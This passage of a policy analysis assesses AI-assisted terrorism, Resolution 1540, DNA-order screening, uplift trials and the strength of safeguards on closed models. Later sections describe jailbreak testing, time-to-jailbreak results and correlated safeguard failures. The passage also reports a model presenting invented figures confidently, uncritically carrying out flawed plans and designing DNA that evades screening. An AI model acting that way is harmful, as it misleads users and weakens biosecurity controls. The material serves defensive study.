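Advice is the hardest of the three. Export rules commonly exempt information that is already public, and much of what a novice needs may be public. A model could give real uplift by selecting, explaining and correcting such information without revealing anything on a control list. To cover this, a government would have to regulate the help rather than the information, for instance by making hosts responsible for taking reasonable precautions.

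Officials and scholars have begun to discuss these questions. They considered AI, remotely used services and "intangible technology transfers" (of know-how or data, with no physical shipment) at a symposium in June 2026, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). These discussions have not changed the resolution's text or produced a common list. For now, Resolution 1540 does little to compel governments to regulate AI models, though it gives those willing to do so a good reason.

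### Two decades of implementation

States' first reports were due six months after the 2004 vote. By the start of 2023, 185 states had submitted one, and 124 of these had provided additional information. The total was still 185 when the Committee's chair briefed the Council in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*. Eight states had not reported, despite the Council's repeated requests. *Non-Proliferation* (2026), by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council, gives the same total in March 2026.

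A reporting rate of 96 percent is weak evidence of controls in practice, because a state may report before it has all its laws in place. The Committee records national measures in a matrix. An "X" means that the Committee considers a state to have taken steps or cited a relevant law, not that the state has fully met its obligation. In 2025, South Korea asked whether the matrix template, last revised in 2017, still suited newer technologies.

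Other figures suggest that implementation is much less complete than reporting. By the August 2025 briefing, 48 states had submitted plans or priorities for carrying out the resolution. By March 2026, 157 had named an official as a contact point, which is useful but doesn't require a law. UNODA reports that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have enacted export control legislation, 22 years after the Council required all states to have such controls. Liberia last submitted a national report in 2013.

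Many governments lack the staff and equipment to carry out the resolution. The chair reported 33 requests for assistance from 24 states, and in 2007 Peru, Indonesia and others had already told the Council that small states struggled even to produce the reports. This shortage matters less for regulating AI hosts than for controlling weapons materials. The companies that run the most capable closed models are concentrated in a few countries with large bureaucracies, so rules for those companies wouldn't need a competent regulator in every country. Chemicals, pathogens and laboratory equipment are far more widespread, and a plotter can look for the country with the weakest controls.

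The Committee has little power to improve the situation. It consists of the fifteen members of the Council, does not investigate or prosecute violations and cannot impose sanctions. By contrast, the 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues provides for inspectors, deadlines for answering complaints and, ultimately, military force. Governments accepted Resolution 1540 partly because it required much less of them. That makes a similar resolution on AI misuse easier to imagine, but its enforcement might well be just as weak.

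On 30 November 2022 the Council voted 15–0 to adopt Resolution 2663, which extended the Committee's mandate until 30 November 2032, with a full review of implementation after five years and another before the mandate ends. The negotiation was difficult. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022) describes how Russia objected to an annex on the duties of the Committee's Group of Experts, and Mexico then removed the annex from its draft. China, India and Russia preferred to settle the matter inside the Committee.

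During the parallel review of the original resolution, members argued over how to refer to new and emerging technologies, and the final recommendations were fairly general. Resolution 2663 calls on the Committee and all UN members to take account of non-state actors' use of rapid advances in science and technology. That wording is broad enough to include AI, but it does not specifically require them to regulate models.

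The 1540 Committee was deadlocked in 2025 and 2026. Its experts' proposals need its approval, and any single member can block them by objecting. In August 2025 the United States accused Russia of keeping experts away from events on sensitive subjects, including the development of synthetic pathogens, and accused China of blocking that year's programme of work in a dispute over export controls. China denied the accusation. Members revised the programme six times but never adopted it.

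Council members agreed on the 2026 programme after a single draft. A British official who led the work told UNODA that her team had deliberately left out subjects likely to cause disagreement. But the Council had not agreed who would chair its committees, so in March 2026 the United States gave the annual briefing as that month's Council president. The Group of Experts then had six members instead of nine, and a comprehensive review was due by December 2027.

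The duties bind states whether or not the Committee has a chair. But delays of this kind make it unlikely that the Committee will soon produce a common list or minimum standard for AI, because the members now in dispute would have to agree to it. Governments that want minimum safeguards may have to agree on them outside the Committee.

### What Council members say about AI

At the August 2025 briefing, Algeria said that rapid technological advances, including AI, had intensified the threat of terrorists obtaining these weapons. In March 2026, China named AI, 3D printing, gene editing and synthetic biology as sources of serious risk, and said that all countries should strengthen oversight to prevent non-state actors from misusing them. It also wanted the UN to be the main channel for developing rules in these fields.

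At the same meeting, Britain's representative, MacNaughtan, said that the rapid spread of new technologies had made the threat "more acute, not less" (*Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*). Panama raised the growing transfer of intangible knowledge. The United States focused on legislation, enforcement and illicit trade by groups such as the Houthis, and did not mention AI in its statement.

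Russia supports the resolution but called it unacceptable to bring the development of new technologies into the Committee's work. On terrorists and AI, China's position is therefore closer to Britain's than to Russia's. This fits the claim that the two leading AI powers share an interest in keeping weapons from terrorists. But China attached a condition, asking that non-proliferation not come at the expense of scientific progress or developing countries' access to technology. Qi Haotian's case for rules aimed at specific high-risk uses rests on a similar concern.

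### Biology's missing inspectors

The institutions that support Resolution 1540 are weakest for biological weapons, which are the weapons that cause most concern about AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspectors for nuclear materials, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has them for chemical weapons. The life sciences have no single international organisation of that kind, according to a chapter on the resolution from Brookings (2016).

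The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no system for verifying that its parties comply. States spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. A small support unit in Geneva helps members with meetings and national measures, but it cannot inspect laboratories. Verification is hard partly because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and because companies fear losing trade secrets to inspectors.

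This history is awkward for both sides of the debate on a cap. Downstream controls on biology must rely on national enforcement, with no international body to find the gaps. But if states would not accept intrusive inspection to enforce a ban on weapons they had all renounced, they may be just as reluctant to let a rival's inspectors into their data centres, even though data centres are easier to find than small laboratories.

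### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The most promising control on biological materials is the screening of DNA orders by the private companies that fill them. Researchers send a company the sequence they need, and it makes the DNA and ships it. A careful company first uses software to compare the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and staff investigate any match. The company also verifies the customer's identity and checks whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. It can then fill the order, request more information or refuse, and it may alert the authorities.

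Like other controls on materials, screening gene synthesis orders works whichever AI model a plotter used, and it places little burden on states because it affects only a narrow trade. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that includes Chinese suppliers, have promised to screen orders. A company outside the group can save money by skipping the checks unless the law requires them.

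At the start of 2026 the law was patchy in all three of the largest jurisdictions.

- **United States.** Federal guidance has asked companies to screen since 2010, but compliance is voluntary. A White House framework of 2024 would have required researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. No federal statute required every supplier to screen.
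- **European Union.** In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make checks on sequences and customers compulsory. The proposal still needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.
- **China.** The Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, places general duties on biotechnology research and development. It contains no explicit rule that suppliers must screen every order.

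Tests have found serious gaps in suppliers' screening. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that they had placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and that 36 shipped them. Most people lack the skill to assemble a virus from fragments, but the orders should still have caused concern.

In a 2025 study in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues used AI design tools to produce altered versions of known harmful proteins. They ran the corresponding DNA sequences through screening software, which missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions judged most likely to keep their function. The team did not make the proteins, so the study doesn't show how many would have been harmful. The result is fairly encouraging about how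 quickly defenders can fix a known weakness, but it has little bearing on DNA suppliers that don't screen at all. Laboratories can also buy machines that make short pieces of DNA on site, so they don't have to order those pieces from a supplier.

Resolution 1540 already requires states to keep "appropriate effective" controls on related materials, and a government could reasonably treat compulsory screening of synthetic DNA as part of that duty. But the resolution does not mention synthetic DNA and has no common list or inspectorate, so a state that declines to require screening faces little pressure under it.

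### Can controls on goods work for files?

Sceptics have good reason to doubt that a regime like Resolution 1540's can contain AI. A customs officer may find a drum of chemicals, but a copy of a model's weights can cross a border without passing a checkpoint. An inventory check can reveal a theft of chemicals but not the theft of a copied file, because the original is still there. Export licensing depends on the seller knowing the buyer, and once a developer has published weights, there is no later transaction for a government to license.

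The objection is strongest after a model's weights have been published. Until then, a government can require the developer to restrict access to the weights, keep logs and protect the weights from theft. These duties resemble the accounting and physical protection that Resolution 1540 already requires for sensitive items. Governments also have long experience of controlling blueprints and technical data, which have always been harder to contain than machinery.

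Once weights are public, prevention depends more on controls on materials and on policing, where enforcement is uneven, so the case for a cap depends partly on how well these work. In the earlier example with a careless supplier, deployment safeguards removed 40 percent of the risk and controls on materials stopped 60 percent of the rest, so a cap cost slightly more than the loss it would prevent. If those controls stopped only 20 percent of the rest, the safeguards and controls together would remove 52 percent of the risk. A cap would then prevent a loss of about 38 at a cost of 20, provided that it came before the dangerous model existed. The cap breaks even if the controls stop a little over 58 percent of the risk that remains after safeguards.

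Nobody has measured the true figure. The DNA tests can't supply it, because a plotter who receives a fragment still has most of the work to do, and a plotter refused by one supplier may try another. Stricter screening would raise the figure for pathogens that an attacker has to build from ordered DNA, but not for chemical agents or for pathogens collected from nature or stolen from a laboratory.

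## What trials and recorded plots show about AI help to terrorists

How much a state should give up to stop AI-assisted terrorism depends on L, the loss it expects if nobody takes any measures. Experiments can measure how much an AI model helps people with laboratory work or planning, and past plots show what terrorists have tried and how well they did it. Together they narrow the range of reasonable guesses for L, though they don't give an exact figure.

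### A laboratory trial with novices

Most early public studies of uplift, such as Soice and colleagues (2023) and Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), tested planning or information search without laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, had suggested measuring uplift this way.

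The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

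Participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy. Staff told participants the goal of each task but not the method, and left them to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

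The main outcome was finishing the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, and those in the AI group who succeeded did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the introductory one into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the others completed each step except one.

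So few people finished the whole sequence that the team also pooled the results from all five tasks, an analysis it had not planned in advance. The team estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On that estimate, AI probably helped a little, but it may have made no difference or even hindered people. For the full sequence of three core tasks, the same analysis gave a factor of 1.32, so multiplying 1.4 across the three tasks, which gives nearly 3, would overstate the effect.

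The trial was too small to settle whether AI helps. The team had planned for success rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and a separate panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the success rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The interval around the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times, which includes the roughly twofold benefit the panel expected.

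The participants' records suggest why AI didn't help more. In the DNA task, people with AI first requested supplies sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because much laboratory skill is easier to show than to describe. Heavy AI users did no better in the cell task than light users.

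The trial was easier than making a weapon in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to acquire materials, hide from the police or combine the tasks into one project. But they worked four hours a day and couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, which made it harder. A determined attacker might also persist for years. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, because the models and people's skill in using them are improving.

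### What developers concluded about their 2026 models

Developers have reached more worrying conclusions about newer models. Anthropic uses two thresholds, which fairly closely match the distinction between known and novel weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom even a well-resourced team would now need to develop a novel one.

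In its June 2026 system card (a report on safety tests) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, though it said it was difficult to be fully confident about this. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It expected the model to speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances.

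Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, gives the same verdict of CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had made the same judgement "with some uncertainty" about Claude Mythos 5.1, from which Opus 5.5 differed only modestly. Anthropic considered the uplift from its smaller Claude Sonnet 5 to be limited for people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, so the danger varies a good deal even among one company's models.

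OpenAI had already taken a similar step in July 2025, when it began to treat its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability. In OpenAI's framework, "High" means a model could give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat. The company called the decision a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help.

Anthropic's evidence on Mythos 5 includes several small exercises with people, all of them on paper. The table sets them beside the laboratory trial.

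| Study | People with AI | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory work | 77 novices, mid-2025 models | 76 novices with only the internet | 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6% |
| Anthropic, biological attack planning | Five teams of three, Mythos 5 | No team without the model described | Moderate to high uplift at most stages, but critical gaps in every plan |
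| Anthropic, novel chemical agents | Seven chemists with PhDs, Mythos 5 | Three with only the internet | Mostly moderate uplift |
| Anthropic, protecting a crop from disease | Six pairs, Mythos 5 | Graders' estimate of the time needed without AI | 16 hours, against an estimated 40 to 95 working days |

Anthropic considers the crop exercise its strongest single sign of CB-2 capability. Six pairs, each made up of a biologist and an expert in using AI models, had to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs, which suggests that the model made up for the generalists' missing knowledge. But six pairs are very few, and all of them had the model, so graders had to estimate the time saved without a comparison group.

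The model also had serious weaknesses. It made arithmetic mistakes, presented invented figures as confidently as sourced ones, and wrote optimistic plans that reviewers had to make it revise. It rarely produced anything reviewers considered new. Anthropic could not test whether the biological designs would work.

One automated test measured whether Mythos 5 could design DNA fragments that would get past suppliers' screening and still assemble as intended. The model succeeded for two of ten pathogens against at least one screening method. Anthropic isn't sure that such results predict success in practice, but they suggest that AI may weaken controls on materials as well as teach people to use those materials.

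A company that judges its own model may understate the danger to avoid delaying a release, or overstate it rather than risk missing a real threat. The company also sets the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, records that Anthropic has changed its novel-weapons threshold since the previous report. In an outside review of Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR urged the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger exercises with people and commission independent risk assessments.

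### How a null result and a crossed threshold can both be right

Novices gained little from AI in the 2025 trial, even though companies were treating their models as dangerous in novices' hands. Part of the explanation is that the models have changed, since the trial ended in August 2025, ten months before Anthropic published its card for Mythos 5. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also gave GPT-5 its "High" label at release, and participants in the AI group could use GPT-5 for about the last two weeks of the trial.

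The users differed too, and a novice may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Anthropic found that testers with more expertise got more out of Mythos 5, and that its performance dropped quickly when the user steered it badly. Even the testers it called non-experts in the chemical exercise had doctorates in chemistry, so their results are relevant to a group that has recruited scientists but much less so to a teenager without scientific training.

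The laboratory trial and Anthropic's exercises also measured success very differently. The trial required a living culture or a working virus that staff could measure, while the exercises required a plan that graders found convincing. Such a plan can still fail in the laboratory. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a test of practical virology questions, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts. But the models in the laboratory trial had been among the best of their time on such tests, and their users still struggled to assemble DNA.

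Hong and colleagues would have reported an effect only if the data were hard to explain by chance, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI apply safeguards when they can't confidently rule an effect out. If the true benefit to novices were a factor of 1.4, a trial of this size would usually fail to detect it, and a cautious company would still be right to act. A government would therefore be wrong to cite the trial as proof of safety, or the companies' safety threshold as proof that novices can now build weapons.

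### Groups that tried without AI

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the best-documented example of a non-state actor with money, scientists and a wish to kill on a vast scale. The subway attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. The cult also tried to use biological weapons but killed nobody with them. The anthrax it released in Tokyo in 1993 turned out to be a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from a Washington think tank, notes that the cult had numerous scientists and engineers but achieved only limited weaponisation.

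The Aum case can support opposite conclusions about AI. Aum's members had technical training but lacked experience with the particular agents, and a good model might have pointed out mistakes they could not see, which suggests that AI would help this kind of group. But Aum also lacked judgement. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5 tended to accept whatever framing the user gave it and sometimes carried out plans after detecting flaws in them. Such a model would be too uncritical to make up for poor judgement in a cult whose scientists hesitate to bring their leader bad news.

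Other attempts support the view that expertise and access to materials have mattered most. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s, yet it has never demonstrated a serious operational capability. The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 were much more effective than Aum's releases. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the letters. If that is right, the attacker already had the skill and the material that other plotters struggled to get.

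### Plots in which attackers used AI

Terrorists and other attackers use AI. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps technology companies deal with terrorist activity, tracks incidents. By 2026 it had recorded more than 30 cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and it links them to more than 70 deaths.

The plots that analysts describe in detail involve guns and explosives. CSIS cites an Indian charge sheet over the Delhi bombing of November 2025, which reportedly says the main suspect used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making an explosive device. *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), a Breaking Defense opinion piece by the defence analyst Ryan Brobst, adds the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 and a Canadian school shooting in February 2026. It also mentions ISIS operatives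 who asked AI for help with bombs, and a study that found Boko Haram using AI to plan attacks and fix weapons. None of these examples involves a biological or chemical weapon.

The tracker's death toll doesn't measure uplift, because an attack might have killed just as many people without the chatbot's advice. The Las Vegas attacker was an active-duty US Army special forces soldier, so he may have needed little help. The count could also be too low, because investigators have to find the conversations, and plots come to light through prosecutions months or years after they begin.

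More worrying evidence about biology involves people who may not be terrorists. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which users' work could have supported biological weapons. In two, researchers wanted help with experiments to enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic said the cases did not show an imminent biological threat arising from its models, but did show significant research by "state actors of concern" who routinely evaded its access controls.

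These cases matter for the argument about a cap because rival states may find it harder to agree on limits to research that one of them sponsors than on denying help to terrorists. The cases also show how difficult it is to infer intent, since the same question about a virus could come from someone developing a vaccine or a weapon.

### Do terrorists want such weapons?

Sceptics doubt that most terrorists would use AI for biological or chemical weapons, even if the AI worked well. CSIS calculates that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. A failed experiment costs a group money, exposes its members and embarrasses it in front of supporters, so most groups stay with methods they trust. Even very violent groups usually want political results, and an epidemic could kill their own followers. On this account, terrorists rarely pioneer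 new methods of attack, though they quickly adopt new means of communication, from newspapers to social media.

Past warnings give the sceptics some support. Western leaders in the early 2000s feared that terrorists would soon have weapons of mass destruction, and President Obama warned in 2009 of terrorist cyberattacks. Since then, no one has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Sceptics also argue that work on imagined catastrophes takes officials' time away from knife and vehicle attacks. Brobst similarly thinks AI companies have neglected conventional weapons.

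Someone could accept nearly all of this and still be worried. If terrorists like tools that are cheap, simple and hard to detect, a published model without safeguards suits them well. But a terrorist may find the model easy to run and still have no laboratory, materials or experience. The worry is therefore stronger for conventional bombs than for biological weapons, where the practical work remains difficult.

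A better reply is that the sceptics describe typical terrorists, while a single exceptional group could cause a catastrophe. CSIS itself makes an exception for cults and for people the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists". Such people have no community to protect and may want mass death for its own sake. Many are isolated and unskilled, so a model that could make up for their missing skills would matter. Bettelheim and Owens cite a 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70 percent of whom thought that AI already raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. The experts ranked lower barriers for less skilled groups and states above other dangers. The survey measures expert opinion rather than the risk itself.

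### What a state could infer about its expected loss

A government could start with conventional attacks, because it has real cases to count. AI probably makes some attackers a little more competent, and deaths may well increase. But terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and bombs, and a cap on future training would do little to stop attackers like those on record, who used models that were available in 2025 or early 2026.

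The rest of L depends on a catastrophe that has not happened. Let p be the chance of such an attack over a decade without AI, u the factor by which AI multiplies that chance, and H the harm it would do. The extra loss due to AI is then

p(u − 1)H.

The calculation leaves out attacks that would have happened anyway, because no limit on AI could prevent them. For illustration only, suppose that H is 100,000, as in the earlier example, and that u is 1.42, the figure from the laboratory trial. The trial doesn't show that AI would make a whole attack 1.42 times as likely. The last column uses the earlier assumptions that a cap removes 80 percent of the remaining loss and costs 20.

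| Chance of a catastrophe in a decade without AI | Extra loss due to AI | A cap is worth its cost if downstream measures remove less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 420 | 94% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 42 | 40% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.2 | No level: the loss is too small |

If a government believes the first row, it has a strong reason to consider a cap unless its safeguards are excellent. A government that believes the third row should reject this argument for a cap even without safeguards, though cheap measures might still be worthwhile. The two governments may agree about what AI can do and differ only about how often someone capable and determined would try.

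The historical record can't settle that disagreement. If a type of attack has not occurred in fifty years, the usual statistical rule excludes, with 95 percent confidence, only annual chances above about 6 percent. All three rows assume annual chances of about 0.1 percent or less. The failures of Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda are a reason to prefer the lower rows, but they come from very few groups, and governments with secret intelligence on current plots may estimate the chances differently.

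The extra loss also depends on u, which is uncertain. At the top of the trial's interval, 2.62, the extra loss in the middle row would be 162. At any value below 1, AI would reduce the danger. The trial measured only how well people did after they agreed to take part. AI might also persuade more people to begin, and in the laboratory the group with AI did start more of the tasks. If twice as many people attempted an attack and each was 1.42 times as likely to succeed, u would be 2.84 and the extra loss in the middle row would be 184. A cap would then be worth its cost unless downstream measures removed at least 86 percent of the danger.

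Novel weapons could also raise H, so Anthropic's judgement that its models fall short of CB-2 matters more to L than the trial with novices. If a later model could replace the scarcest experts, the groups to worry about would be those that already have money and some trained scientists, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

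## How well safeguards and access controls work on closed models

The case against a cap depends on s, the share of the expected loss that downstream measures remove. That case assumes that a company can sell a highly capable model to the public and still keep terrorists from getting dangerous help from it. Developers and the British government have tested that assumption on closed models since 2024. Safeguards have become much harder to defeat, but mainly at a few companies and mainly for biological weapons.

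### The layers, from refusal to withdrawal

Steph Guerra, a biologist who led a study of AI and biosecurity at the think tank RAND (2026), recommends nine overlapping measures because "no single intervention is going to be bulletproof". Companies that host closed models also rely on several layers of safeguards.

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining to give dangerous help. This stops most people who ask for such help openly. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that the model helps anyway, and a universal jailbreak works on most dangerous requests in a field. Refusal training is vulnerable to jailbreaks because the model's response to a request depends only on the conversation, half of which the user writes.

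Filters are separate programs that check requests and answers and block anything that looks dangerous, so a user who tricks the model into answering still has to get past the filter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-step filter for the company's flagship model. A fast classifier picks out anything related to biology or cyberattacks, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether to block it. But a filter does little to stop requests that are dangerous only because of who is making them.

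Account monitoring can reveal a pattern in questions that look harmless one by one. OpenAI may then ban or restrict the account. It may also have the model refuse a wider range of requests from that user, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). By then the user may already have received some useful answers. OpenAI warns that attackers can split a cyber operation into permissible steps across several accounts and products.

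Identity checks make a ban harder to escape, because a banned user can't simply open another account. They also let a host turn away people it already has reason to suspect. They do little against a first-time attacker with a clean record or someone using a stolen account.

Vetted access gives approved scientists and security professionals help that the host refuses to everyone else. This lets the host be stricter with the general public, but vetting can't exclude a malicious insider, such as the biodefence scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001.

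As a last resort, the host can withdraw the model. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos model (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #76*, 2026). Three days after the launch, the US government barred non-US citizens from both models, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let Fable search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic knew too little about its users to tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July with a better system for detecting jailbreaks. The episode shows that a host can recall a closed model within days, though it can't take back answers the model has already given.

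### Tests of biological-weapons filters

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a first version that raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares three successors with a filter of the earlier design.

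Testers working for bounties looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of the questions and those answers were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Filter | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Methods that worked on all eight questions | Computing cost, earlier design = 100 |
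|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 |
| Judges each answer together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 |
| Adds a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

The final version of the filter first checks the model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra computing power, and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier that needs more. In a trial on a month of real traffic, it flagged 0.05 percent of requests for refusal. So cost is no longer a good reason for a company to go without such a filter.

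The evidence that the final version is harder to beat is weaker than the table suggests. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and testers would have found one or none by chance about 12 percent of the time. The third filter's zero overstates its strength, because experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. All these figures also come from the company that built the filters.

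A successful jailbreak may leave the attacker with a less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attack methods on Claude Opus 4 and measured its score on a set of hard science questions. The score fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one method and 49 percent under the other. The gap between the two methods worries them because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce the model's capability less.

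OpenAI tested Astra's refusals without filters. Astra responded safely to 99.8 percent of the most severe biological prompts, compared with 94.3 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of high-risk biological prompts designed as jailbreaks, Astra responded safely to 97.3 percent and Sol to 5.8 percent. The second comparison favors Astra because OpenAI's automated attackers had built the prompts to defeat earlier models, although half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra.

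SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9 percent of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer's figure for Astra was 99.8 percent. The two organisations used different prompts, and SecureBio has noted that the answers a model does give can vary a good deal in risk. Even so, the gap is a reason not to treat the developer's figure as the share of dangerous requests that its safeguards would stop.

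### How long experts need to break them

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The specialists broke the first model's safeguards against biological misuse in ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the second's. Under these attacks, the first model complied with 98 percent of harmful requests and the second with 89 percent.

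By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and the jailbreaks drew out answers nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's. Two months later it announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In the spring of 2026, its team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

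Seven hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for an isolated novice, who the Institute expects would need far longer, but a minor one for an organisation with money and skilled members. If the expert publishes the method, it is no longer an obstacle for anyone, as the ten-minute result shows. How well the safeguards work therefore depends heavily on how fast the host notices and fixes a weakness. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock response team for this purpose, and a fix to a closed model applies to every user at once.

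Safeguards are also strongest in biology. For one model, the Institute needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests but only ten minutes for another kind of harmful request. Safeguards therefore probably do less to stop the terrorists who have actually used AI, since they wanted help with guns and explosives.

### Why several layers can fail together

Several imperfect layers of safeguards can provide strong protection if they fail independently. For example, if three such layers each missed 10 percent of dangerous requests, only 0.1 percent would get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

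That multiplication is valid only if a request that fools one layer is no more likely than any other to fool the next. Suppose instead that 1 percent of dangerous requests use a jailbreak that defeats every layer at once, while each layer still misses 10 percent overall. Each layer then misses about 9.1 percent of the remaining requests, and the three together miss

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.0107,

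or about 1.07 percent. That is more than ten times the figure for independent layers.

| Dangerous requests that defeat every layer at once | Requests that get past all three layers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.07% |
| 5% | 5.01% |
| 10% | 10% |

Each layer misses 10 percent in every row, so a company that tested its layers one at a time could not tell the best case from the worst. In the last row, the second and third layers add nothing.

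In practice, a model's safeguards can fail on the same attacks because developers often train them on similar examples. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two ordinary filters tended to rise and fall together. Scores from a check on the model's internal activity tracked the filters' scores less closely, and combining that check with one filter stopped more attacks than combining two filters. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its filters to make shared failures less likely. But attackers also cause shared failures, because they discard attempts that any layer blocks and keep those that get through.

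A determined attacker can also try many times. If independent layers together miss only 0.1 percent of dangerous requests, an attacker who makes 1,000 different attempts still has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. If the host bans an account after 20 dangerous requests, the chance of success per account is about 2 percent, and the attacker needs 50 accounts to make 1,000 attempts. Account monitoring and identity checks are therefore worth having even when the filters are very good.

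OpenAI worries less about a single dangerous answer because it expects a plotter to need tailored help repeatedly, over many steps. The laboratory trial with novices gives that view some support, since participants ran into trouble at many different points. Repeated requests also give the host more chances to detect misuse. But a universal jailbreak can work as easily on later requests as on the first, until the host detects it.

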